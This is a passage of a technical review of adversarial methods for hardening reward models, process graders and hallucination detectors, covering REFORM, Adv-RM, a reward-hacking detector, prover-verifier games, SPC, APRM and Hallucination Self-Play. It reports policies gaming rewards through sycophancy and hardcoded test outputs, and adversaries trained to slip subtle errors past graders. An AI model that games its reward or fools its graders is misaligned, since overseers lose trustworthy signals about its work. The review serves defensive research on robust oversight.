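The reward model was trained on complete answers, but here it scores partial ones. Pathmanathan and Huang accept that this has no firm theoretical basis and rely on earlier experiments in which it worked well enough. The alternative, estimating the average score over every way the answer might continue, would take far too much computation.

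To find bad answers with high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang reverse the method. They use a language model trained on preference data with the labels swapped, so that it writes answers people would reject, and the search maximises r + α log π(w). In both directions, they label an answer good or bad according to which language model wrote it. These labels are correct only if steering doesn't turn a good answer into a bad one, or the reverse, and they use Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check samples for this.

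Some published examples show how badly a reward model can misjudge such text. When a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, a refusal full of stray capitals and misspellings scores −1.2, while an answer that describes how to do it scores 2.1. The model can also score such text too high. A misspelled answer on stealing personal data scores 6.0, while the two original answers score 3.4 and 2.8. Both examples also show noise in the preference data, since the answer marked as preferred is itself harmful.

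### Which pairs REFORM repairs

Generating variants of every training pair would be slow, so REFORM uses only the 5% with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, which the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. To support this choice, Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier research in which low-loss pairs had an unusually strong influence on what a reward model learned. The current reward model has little left to learn from the original pairs, but it ranks every new pair wrongly, because the filter keeps a good variant only if it scores below the original rejected answer and a bad variant only if it scores above the original preferred one.

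On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, a collection of human preferences about chatbot answers, this raises the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The increase is exactly 10%, or one good and one bad variant for every selected pair. Reaching that total would require every variant to pass the filter, so the real number is probably lower. RRM used 340,296 pairs on the same data.

Accuracy after retraining depends heavily on the method. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together, its accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of preferences about safety, was 67.0%, against 68.75% for the original. When they instead fine-tuned the original model on the new pairs alone, accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.3%. Fine-tuning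 on a few thousand adversarial pairs can evidently erase most of what a reward model has learned if the training data includes no ordinary answers.

### What REFORM's tests measure

REFORM's search was clearly better than two simpler methods at finding good answers that scored too low. Those methods were random rewording and asking a language model to vary attributes such as clarity and length. The simpler methods also worked for finding bad answers that scored too high, and REFORM's coverage of these was incomplete. Considering ten or more candidate tokens at each step improved the coverage but made the text less readable. The results on bad answers weaken the case for involving the grader in the search, because a policy exploits bad answers that score too high.

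To test the repaired reward models, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama-3 70B alter the preferred answers in 512 test pairs in four ways they had chosen by hand:

- padding the answer with extra words;
- putting harmful words in capitals;
- repeating harmful words;
- misspelling harmful words.

They then measured how many correct rankings the reward model lost. The original models lost a large share under some of these attacks, and one padded answer's score fell from 4.6 to −15.4. After retraining, both a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost fewer correct rankings on average than before, and fewer than with RRM. In the version published at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang put the average improvement at 35% to 45%.

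The exception was capitalisation, where they report "a slight drop", apparently meaning that the retrained model was a little less robust than before. This is surprising because stray capitals appear in the answers that the search found. Either the training data had too few such answers, or learning about one pattern of capitals did little to help with another.

Accuracy on unaltered answers fell only slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, those losses are about three and nine pairs, well within the range of chance. However, the low starting accuracies mean these are fairly weak reward models, and stronger ones might have fewer errors that are this easy to repair.

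A larger limitation is that all four tests alter the *preferred* answer. They measure whether a good answer keeps its score after being disfigured, not whether the retrained model still overrates bad answers. Training the model to tolerate disfigured text could even worsen that problem. Pathmanathan and Huang consider whether a reward model that tolerates padding and odd spelling might teach a policy to produce them. They answer that the policy starts from a model that doesn't write this way, and that the usual drift penalty keeps it close to that model.

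That's a reasonable answer for short training runs, but two of the paper's examples are a little worrying. One column of scores has an unclear heading but appears to come from the retrained model. If so, that model gives the padded answer 4.5 and the original 3.8. It also gives an answer about a cyberattack 8.75 when the answer is stuffed with repeated harmful words, and 3.4 without them. A policy could learn to exploit either preference.

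The policy experiments are inconclusive. Pathmanathan and Huang used the retrained reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, to train a policy by reinforcement learning, and to rank pairs of answers from which another policy learned directly. Gemini rated the resulting answers about as harmless as before or slightly more so, and their readability and variety changed little. But the researchers stopped the reinforcement learning early, before over-optimisation would normally show. They didn't show that training stays useful for longer, as Adv-RM did, and they don't report attacking the retrained model again.

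Some individual repairs are encouraging. The score for a factual answer to "What is crack cocaine?" rose from −19.6 to 6.1, and the score for a refusal to help someone manipulate public records rose from −11.8 to 5.7. Instructions for robbing a petrol station also rose, from −13.4 to −4.75. That score is still below zero, as it should be, but the increase suggests that retraining made the model's low scores generally less extreme as well as correcting mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the retrained model is robust to everything, since no search through possible texts could generate every failure.

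### Adding a detector

Adv-RM and REFORM both try to build the correction into the reward model's score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate detector to recognise undeserved scores. The detector is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters. Its input is the reward model's internal activations, the 4,096 numbers from which the final layer computes the score, and its output is an estimate of the probability A that the answer is genuinely good.

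Two answers can get the same score for different reasons, and the activations may preserve the difference. Beigi and colleagues provide decent evidence for this. They collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploitative ones, all with similarly high scores. The detector's average probability that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. GPT-4, which could only read the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

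An adversary and a detector train against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The adversary's reward is the reward model's score plus half of log A, where A is the detector's probability for the answer. An answer loses nothing when A is 1 and about 0.8 points when A is 0.21. A drift penalty keeps the adversary's writing plausible.

Some of the adversary's high-scoring answers are good, so the detector can't treat them all as exploits. Beigi and colleagues choose the detector's negative examples using a suspicion score, (1 − C) × G. G is how far the adversary's answer outscores the answer people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the move from the rejected answer to the adversary's answer, in activation space, follows the move from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the rejected, preferred and adversarial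 answers score 1, 2 and 4, G is 2. The suspicion score is then 0.2 if C is 0.9, where the answer seems better in the usual way, and 1.8 if C is 0.1.

When they later train a policy, they multiply the reward by A squared, or by A cubed for coding tasks. At the average probabilities above, squaring lets a genuine answer keep 79% of its reward and an exploit 4%. This only makes sense for positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero would raise it. Beigi and colleagues also tried giving the adversary this multiplied reward, and the share of its answers that were verified exploits fell from 71% to 44%. Good answers earn the multiplied reward too, so the adversary drifted towards writing them. Adv-RM's second reward model is meant to solve the same problem.

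Their experiments include Adv-RM and a reward model fine-tuned on the answers that their own adversary found. These are the results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hardcoding the expected output.

| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Gamed coding tasks | Held-out coding tests passed |
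|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model fine-tuned on the adversary's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary reward model with the detector | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

This is useful evidence because the researchers had no stake in making Adv-RM look good. Adv-RM removed more than a third of the gaming and over half of the extra sycophancy that ordinary training introduced, with no loss of coding ability. But InFoRM, which limits how much information the reward model can use and involves no adversary, brought gaming down to 36.1% and sycophancy to 43.7%. Adv-RM did better on helpfulness, scoring 72.8 to InFoRM's 65.2. Beigi and colleagues think Adv-RM struggles with gaming and sycophancy because its two reward models learned the same biases from the same data,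 so their scores rarely differ on flattery or gamed tests.

The reward with the detector did best of the four in the table on every measure, and the pattern was the same with two other policies. The policy trained on it still showed far more gaming than the starting policy. The detector needs access to the reward model's activations, which users of a commercial grader don't have. It may also miss errors that came from the preference data, because an answer that follows the preferred direction looks genuine even when the annotators were wrong. Training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

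It is less clear whether a detector is better than retraining in general. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-off fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the detector monitors the policy throughout training. But they freeze the detector before policy training starts, so it is also a fixed target. They also retrained the reward model by fine-tuning it, which REFORM's results show can do a lot of damage, depending on the data used. Perhaps most importantly, they updated the detector repeatedly as the adversary adapted to it, but retrained the reward model only once.

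## Training the adversary and the critic together

A grader learns little from a fixed set of hard negatives once it gets them right. The Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models has almost no gradient on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Graders trained by reinforcement learning typically sample several verdicts on each answer and learn from the differences in reward between them, so they learn nothing from an answer they judge correctly every time.

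Co-training updates the adversary as well as the critic, so that the adversary keeps producing new errors. Researchers freeze one model while the other trains, then swap them. Adv-RM does a coarse version of this, with a new adversary in each of its two rounds. The methods below range from a few long rounds to a swap every five updates. Most of them grade mathematics, where a known final answer makes it easier to tell which solutions are wrong.

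### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get grade-school maths problems right raised its accuracy but made its solutions largely unintelligible. They wanted solutions that a weaker checker could verify, so they used two models from the GPT-4 family, a *prover* that writes solutions and a much smaller *verifier*, the grader, that scores them. The prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly when it is prompted to be helpful (the policy), and for wrong ones that the verifier scores highly when it is prompted to be sneaky (the adversary).

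The goal has two parts. *Completeness* means the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium has both properties in an idealised game where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, a sneaky prover could gain by switching to it. The proof assumes that provers can represent every possible mapping from problems to solutions. Real networks can't, so in their experiments the researchers seek only a verifier that is hard to fool.

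In each round, a fresh verifier trains on a balanced mixture of correct and wrong solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds, labeled using the known answers. A fresh prover then trains against that verifier. No weights carry over between rounds and the amount of verifier training stays the same, so any improvement in the verifier has to come from the data.

The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem. If a solution scores 1.2 above average, the sneaky prover gains 1.2 if the solution is wrong and loses 1.2 if it is correct. It loses 1 point for any solution below the average, right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritised being wrong over being convincing, but it worked less well. With this reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but took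 longer to make them convincing, and it did not consistently need more training to succeed in later rounds. They suspect that the two roles had drifted into recognisably different styles, so the verifier could learn to tell the styles apart instead of judging correctness.

With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions. The two roles share weights, which might have held the sneaky prover back, so the researchers also trained separate sneaky-only provers with three different rewards. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Two of the three still worked against a verifier with a thousandth of the compute until round 4.

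The errors that still fooled the verifier became subtler on average. In one round-3 solution, the sneaky prover adds up 1,150 square feet of wall correctly, then gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore gets four gallons of paint instead of three, and a cost of $100 per flatmate instead of $75. Some of the errors were still crude. Another solution from the same round counts the days from 1 November to 28 February by subtracting 11 from 28.

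Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's work. But that result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. The settings may have been wrong for these sizes, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. If so, the later methods in this section could have the same problem, because they all start the adversary and the grader from the same base model.

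An explicit sneaky role may not be necessary. In another version, the researchers trained a single prover on the verifier's score alone until fewer than a fifth of its solutions were correct, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. Over-optimisation generally began later in successive rounds. But resistance to the other two kinds of attack improved only some of the time, so training against an over-trained prover seems to give less dependable protection than training against an explicitly sneaky one.

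The final helpful prover was less accurate than one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by training one model to solve the problem and a second to translate the solution into a checkable form. This loss matters less to a developer who only wants the verifier.

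### SPC: corrupting single steps

The main aim of *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is to train the critic. The adversary rewrites one correct step of a solution as a wrong one. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the latest step, then writes a short critique that ends with a verdict. Both are copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

The researchers trained both copies before the game began. For the adversary, they took pairs of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K, a large set of maths solutions in which people have labelled every step. GPT-4 explained how to turn each correct step into its incorrect partner, choosing from five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition. The adversary learned from 13,000 of these examples. For the critic, a reasoning model wrote long critiques, a GPT-4 model shortened them, and the researchers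 kept the 21,800 that agreed with the human labels. The later rounds need no new annotation, but they depend on a large amount of existing annotation.

Another language model, the solver, tests whether a rewritten step is really wrong by trying to finish the solution from the original step and from the rewrite. The step counts as wrong only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewrite. The adversary gets a reward of +1 if its step passes this test and the critic accepts it, and −1 otherwise. The critic gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. An adversary that learns only from its contest with the critic can get worse at making real errors. When Chen and colleagues stopped using failed rewrites as negative examples for the adversary, only 12.1% of its steps made the solver fail, down from 21.5% before any adversarial training.

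Tests on three sets of human-labelled steps gave these results:

| Critic | ProcessBench accuracy | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: wrong steps accepted | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70.8% | 67.8% | 25.8% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| Round 1 | 76.8% | 59.4% | 13.9% | 68.4% | 50.7% |
| Round 2 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 23.1% | 68.2% | 47.2% |

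Discrimination improved in every round on all three benchmarks. It rose from 42 points to 52 on PRM800K, and from 10 to 21 on DeltaBench, which uses the long solutions of reasoning models. However, the false-positive rate on DeltaBench also rose by 11 points. The original critic rejected more than half of the correct steps there, and the game mainly made it less strict. That may be a good trade when the critic guides a solver, but it's less attractive for training a policy, which can exploit any wrong step the critic accepts.

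Almost all the improvement on ProcessBench came in the first round, which brought the critic's accuracy to 76.8%. For the second round, Chen and colleagues first set the new adversary against the new critic. It fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding the resulting data cut accuracy to 72.0%. They then set the new adversary against the *original* critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and trained the original critic on the data from both rounds. This brought accuracy to 77.7%, but a 0.9-point gain is about what chance could produce on 3,400 steps.

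Chen and colleagues compare this to chess players, who improve most against equally matched opponents, and suggest that the failed version overfitted. That's a reasonable guess from one comparison. But SPC's best critic never trained on errors aimed at an improved critic, which co-training is supposed to provide. They also didn't test a critic trained for as long on errors from a fixed adversary, so their results can't separate the benefit of adaptation from that of extra data.

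The final critic helped solvers somewhat. With a majority vote over five attempts, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 82.0% of a 500-problem maths test. When the critic also checked each step of its work, the model solved 85.2%. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the score was 23.3% with the critic and 16.7% without it, a difference of two problems out of 30.

### APRM: a faster game

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, alternate between training the two models much more often. In their method, APRM, each model gets five updates while the other stays frozen. Both start as Llama-3.1-8B. The adversary rewrites correct steps from the reference solutions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and the critic, a process reward model, judges the result. Fallible automatic checks decide whether each rewritten step is wrong by comparing it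 with the original.

The players receive these payoffs:

| Rewritten step | Process reward model's verdict | Adversary's payoff | Process reward model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The two payoffs don't add up to the same total in every row, and in the last row both players lose, so this isn't a zero-sum game.

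The adversary gains a point when the grader accepts an error, gets nothing when the grader catches it, and loses a point when its rewrite is actually correct. This penalty discourages some of the most useful attempts. Suppose a crude error is always wrong and the grader accepts it 5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.05. A subtler change is wrong 80% of the time, and the grader accepts 30% of those wrong versions, for an average reward of 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. The reward slightly favors the crude error, even though the subtler change produces 24 hard negatives per hundred attempts and the crude one only 5.

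Half of the process reward model's training steps are correct steps from the reference solutions, and half are incorrect steps from current and past versions of the adversary. The correct steps stop the grader from rejecting everything. If it saw only the adversary's steps and 95% of them were wrong, rejecting them all would earn an average reward of 0.9, but with half the steps correct, the same strategy earns about zero. The incorrect steps from past versions stop the grader from forgetting one kind of error while the adversary produces another. Because the correct steps come from a dataset and the incorrect ones from a language model, the grader could still learn to recognize a step's source instead of checking whether it is correct.

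One example shows how the adversary's errors changed. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The problem asks for the chance of a 2 on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the adversary miscounted the odd faces. After 1,000, it doubled every number on the die instead of only the odd ones. After 3,000, it found the right chance of a 2 in each case (2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one), and its only error was taking the simple average, 1/4. The correct answer is the weighted average, 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

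### What the equilibrium theorems prove

Training two models against each other can go round in circles, with each player returning to an old strategy once the other has forgotten how to counter it. To make this less likely, Juneja and colleagues add two terms to each player's objective:

U′ = U − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀) + c × H(π)

U is the player's average payoff, π its current policy and π₀ its starting policy. The KL term penalises drift from π₀. H is entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more options. Both τ and c are 0.01. The optimiser also uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which damps the cycling.

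Their first theorem is that this game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own. Steps have a maximum length, so the number of possible steps is finite, and the objectives vary smoothly with the policies. Under these conditions, a standard result guarantees an equilibrium whatever the payoffs are. It doesn't guarantee that any setting of a network's weights produces those policies or that training would find them. Juneja and colleagues say so in a footnote, and add that they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

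According to a second theorem, training converges quickly to the equilibrium if the game is *strongly monotone*, which roughly means that the two players' updates, taken together, always pull towards the equilibrium. Juneja and colleagues infer strong monotonicity from the extra terms, which make each player's objective strongly concave in its own policy. That inference doesn't hold for games in general. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y, with objectives xy − 0.005x² and xy − 0.005y². Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own number, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. But from x = y = 1, each player gains by increasing its number, so gradient updates move both numbers away from zero. APRM's game is different, but the paper doesn't show that coefficients of 0.01 are enough to make it strongly monotone when payoffs can be as large as 1.

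Even a complete proof would describe players who adjust their probabilities directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of two 8-billion-parameter networks using small batches of examples, and the objectives are not concave in those weights.

Another theorem concerns *mode collapse*, in which an adversary settles on a few outputs. Under the theorem, every possible step keeps a nonzero probability, but this guarantees only a weak form of variety. In the idealised game, if two steps start out equally likely and one has an average payoff 0.1 higher, that step ends up about 150 times as likely as the other. An adversary could therefore satisfy the theorem while writing almost only one kind of error.

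The theorems also don't show that the process reward model would catch the errors real solvers make, which is what matters most for a grader. At an equilibrium, it would be doing as well as it could against this adversary, but it might still miss errors that the adversary doesn't make.

### APRM's results on mathematics

Most of the evidence for APRM comes from using it to guide other models. A solver writes one step at a time, the process reward model checks it, and the solver can try each step up to five times. The main comparison is with ReST-MCTS, which trains a process reward model on data from a tree search over possible solutions. The prompting methods use no trained grader, and include asking the solver to judge its own steps. "Hard Neg." is a baseline whose name suggests a fixed set of hard negatives. These are plain averages of the accuracies on the five maths benchmarks in the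 November 2025 paper:

| Solver | Best prompting method | ReST-MCTS | Hard Neg. | APRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.8% | 51.0% | not tested | 52.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.6% | 80.3% | not tested | 83.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.7% | 79.9% | 76.2% | 81.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9% | 80.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

APRM does best with every solver and beats ReST-MCTS by an average of 2.3 points. The paper reports a lead of 3.4 points, but its column of averages implies 4.6. The largest discrepancy is with Gemma-3-27B, where that column puts APRM 12.6 points ahead. The largest gap on any single benchmark is 6.4 points, so no weighted average could produce that lead. The column's Hard Neg. averages match the plain means, so the other averages were probably meant to be plain means too.

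The stated lead of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, has a similar problem. The four solvers gain 1.2, 4.7, 4.1 and 2.4 points there, an average of 3.1, while the average gain on OlympiadBench is 5.2. An appendix includes an earlier draft of the same paragraph as an example of editing with a language model, and that draft puts the largest gain on OlympiadBench. The 5.3 may therefore be a mislabeled OlympiadBench figure. Juneja's project page repeats both headline numbers without explaining them, and the ICML 2026 conference summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives no figures.

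APRM still leads after the numbers are corrected, but the correction undermines one of the paper's claims. Juneja and colleagues argue that APRM's advantage over prompting grows with the size of the solver, while ReST-MCTS's advantage shrinks until it falls 7.6 points behind prompting with Gemma-3-27B. That deficit comes from the faulty average. With plain averages, APRM's lead over the best prompting method is 3.1, 3.6, 1.1 and 2.3 points from the smallest solver to the largest, which shows no upward trend.

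The gains are also uneven across benchmarks. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, APRM is on average 0.9 points behind ReST-MCTS, but it is 3.1 points ahead on the other four. Harder negatives may help more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones, as Juneja and colleagues hoped, though four solvers and one training run are weak evidence for this.

The comparison with Hard Neg. is the closest test of whether negatives need to adapt. APRM leads it by 3.3 points with gpt-oss-120b and 5.6 with Gemma-3-27B. With gpt-oss-120b, most of the lead comes from a 10-point gap on OlympiadBench, and the average lead on the other four benchmarks is only 1.6 points. More importantly, the paper never explains how the researchers chose the negatives for Hard Neg., or whether it received as much training as APRM. Hard Neg. also did worse than ReST-MCTS with both solvers, so it may simply be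 a weak baseline.

Juneja and colleagues also tested a version of Adv-RM, which averaged 76.1% with gpt-oss-120b and 59.9% with Gemma-3-27B. They had to adapt it from scoring whole answers to scoring steps, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

APRM's adaptive negatives beat a grader trained without an adversary only when training included both stabilisers, the entropy bonus and the special optimiser. With gpt-oss-20b, the full method averaged 84.7% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 81.3% for ReST-MCTS, which uses no adversary. APRM's average fell to 80.4% without the entropy bonus and to 78.7% without the special optimiser.

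A larger adversary also seemed to help more than a larger grader. Moving both from 8 to 13 billion parameters raised solver accuracy by about 3.8 points, and more of the gain came from the adversary. But the 13-billion-parameter model was Llama 2, which is older and generally worse at maths than the Llama 3.1 model it replaced, so size may not explain the gain. The full method took 72 GPU-hours to train, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS.

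### Science, policy training and missed errors

SciBench, a set of university-level science and maths problems, tests whether a grader trained on competition maths is useful elsewhere. APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points with all four solvers. With three of them it also beat Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that explores several lines of reasoning. But with Gemma-3-12B, the smallest solver, Tree of Thoughts scored 47.6% and APRM 43.2%, so that solver did better without a trained grader. APRM's scores with Gemma were also 3% to 4% higher than ReST-MCTS's, in relative terms, in all ten subjects. Chance would normally make the gains vary more, so it is best not to rely heavily on the Gemma figures.

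Juneja and colleagues give a chemistry problem as an example of transfer. They report that the solver forgot to convert centimetres to metres and that APRM caught the mistake. But the solution they print already has the right pressures, such as 26.9 pascals for a height of 0.28 cm, so either they printed the corrected version or APRM rejected a correct step.

They also used APRM as a reward for training a policy, which is closer to the use that makes a grader's blind spots dangerous. Gemma-3-12B trained on MATH problems with different rewards:

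| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| Correct final answer | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% | 59.8% | 21.0% |
| ReST-MCTS | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 61.4% | 23.3% |
| APRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% | 65.7% | 25.3% |

When used as a training reward, APRM leads ReST-MCTS by an average of 4.4 points, nearly twice its lead when guiding solvers. This is the best evidence that the method improves a training reward. It is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the policies trained on process rewards also received a reward for a correct final answer, which limits how much they can gain by fooling the grader. The process reward is the sum of the grader's probabilities for all the steps, so a policy could raise it by writing more steps. Juneja and colleagues don't report the length of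 the solutions, or how the reward and the true accuracy changed during training.

The trained grader, APRM, repeatedly accepted theorems applied where their conditions did not hold. One solver applied the Alternating Series Test, which requires the signs to alternate from term to term, to a series whose first three terms are negative and next five are positive. Another accepted step applied Jensen's inequality to a function that is concave only up to √3, although the variables could be larger. Juneja and colleagues suggest that their 8-billion-parameter adversary struggles to write errors of this kind. Continued training may not fix that, because the grader can learn to reject everything the adversary writes without getting any practice on errors the adversary cannot write.

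### Hallucination Self-Play: adaptive against fixed

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, ran a clearer comparison between adaptive and fixed adversaries, outside mathematics. Their grader, called a detector, reads a document and a response based on it, then decides whether the response contains a *hallucination*, a claim that the document contradicts or doesn't support. The adversary answers questions about documents and tries to include hallucinations that the detector will miss. Both start from the same base model, though the detector first learns from labelled examples.

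The detector judges each of the adversary's responses ten times. The adversary earns 0.7 if the detector catches the hallucination three times, 0.9 if it catches it once, and nothing if it never does. This rule is meant to produce errors that are hard but learnable. It also limits how far the method can repair a complete blind spot. Even an error that the detector catches 1% of the time will escape all ten checks in about 90% of cases, so the adversary will usually earn nothing for finding it.

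The adversary can earn a reward only if its response leaves out the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. It loses a point for evasive answers. When the researchers removed the first rule, the adversary learned to give faithful answers, which the detector didn't flag. None of the ten they checked by hand contained a hallucination, compared with nine of ten under the full reward.

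The researchers measured F1 on RAGTruth, a set of responses with human-labelled hallucinations. F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen detector that reasons before its verdict scored 70.1 after ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels. Over three rounds of self-play, its score rose to 72.9, 73.8 and then 74.3, close to GPT-4o's 74.5. The adversary's questions all came from one question-answering dataset, but the largest gain was in checking text written from structured data, where F1 rose from 72.2 to 81.4.

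Yang, Liang and colleagues report that even an updated adversary's hallucinations soon become too easy for the detector, which is why they run several rounds. To check that the later gains didn't simply come from more training, they repeated the experiment with an adversary that never learned, keeping the total amount of reinforcement learning the same. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and measured its average F1 across the 11 datasets of a broader benchmark, LLM-AggreFact:

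| Adversary | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained each round | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The fixed adversary was nearly as good for one round. In the second it badly damaged the detector, whose score on one set of news summaries fell from 83.3 to 52.0. The old negatives therefore did harm, whereas negatives that had merely stopped being informative would have left the score unchanged. The detector may have come to rely on features peculiar to the fixed adversary's writing, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. With only one run of each version, it also can't show how often such a collapse would happen.

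The result supports adapting the adversary if a developer plans to keep training. But the 10.8-point gap after round 2 exaggerates the benefit, because a developer who tracked the detector's performance on separate data would have stopped the fixed version after round 1. The final score with the retrained adversary is only 1.1 points higher than the fixed version's score after round 1, and reaching it took two more rounds of adversary training and a second round of detector training.

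## How the generated answers get their labels

Suppose an adversary tries to write bad answers, but 10% of them turn out to be good. The grader accepts 96% of good answers and 65% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 96 good answers and 585 bad ones, so a developer who labelled every accepted answer as bad without checking would be wrong about 14% of the time. Now suppose retraining reduces the share of bad answers the grader accepts to 5%. It still accepts 96 good answers but only 45 bad ones, so the same labelling would be wrong about 68% of the time and would mostly teach the grader to reject good answers.

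A label source has to remove these good answers, and that gets harder as the grader improves. The table assumes a label source that identifies 95% of bad answers.

| Grader's false-positive rate | Share of accepted answers that are good | Mislabelled hard negatives if the label source wrongly flags 5% of good answers | Rate of wrong flags that would keep mislabelling to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 14% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
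| 5% | 68% | 10% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 91% | 36% | 0.09% |

As the grader's false-positive rate falls, the label source's rate of wrong flags has to fall roughly in step to keep the training data equally clean.

The 10% figure is realistic for some adversaries and optimistic for others. In Hallucination Self-Play, nine of the ten responses that the researchers checked by hand contained a hallucination. But in SPC, where an adversary corrupts single steps of maths solutions, Chen and colleagues found that even the best-trained adversary made the solver fail with only 33.6% of its rewritten steps. The solver must have recovered from errors in some of the other steps, but many of those steps were probably still correct. If 60% of an adversary's answers were good, a grader with a 5% false-positive rate would accept about 29 good answers for every bad one.

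A developer might keep only the answers that two label sources both flag. This discards some real hard negatives, but the adversary can write more, whereas a mislabelled one trains the grader to reject a good answer. If each source wrongly flags 5% of good answers and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only 0.25%, and in the table's middle row the mislabelled share drops from 10% to 0.6%. If they make the same mistakes, the second source doesn't lower that share. The sources also need to be independent of the grader, because a source that shares one of the grader's blind spots will never flag the answers that fall in it.

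### A second reward model

Adv-RM treats an answer as bad when the target reward model scores it well and a second reward model scores it very low. Bukharin and colleagues justify not using human labels by citing their attack's success rate. That's reasonable in the first round, but retraining reduces the success rate, so the justification gets weaker each round.

They also tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts answer quality. They trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. On ordinary answers from the starting policy, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05), but on the adversary's answers the correlation was −0.70. Only large disagreements therefore seem to be informative, which supports using disagreement to find hard negatives but not as a general penalty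 during policy training.

It is less clear how well these figures describe the labels. The paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the weighted difference R1 − λR2 in its filter. With λ at 8 or more, the weighted difference is mostly the second model's score with the sign reversed. If that difference were nearly uncorrelated with quality on ordinary answers, the second model's score would be too, and the model would be a poor grader. The −0.05 correlation therefore probably refers to plain disagreement. Even a correlation of −0.70 leaves about half the variation in quality unexplained.

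Adv-RM misses bad answers that both reward models overrate, and it can also mislabel good ones. If the second model scores a good answer too low, the answer becomes a hard negative, and the target is trained to score it low too. People confirmed only 79% of the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter target, so up to about a fifth of the unchecked labels there could have been wrong.

### Labels from whoever wrote the answer

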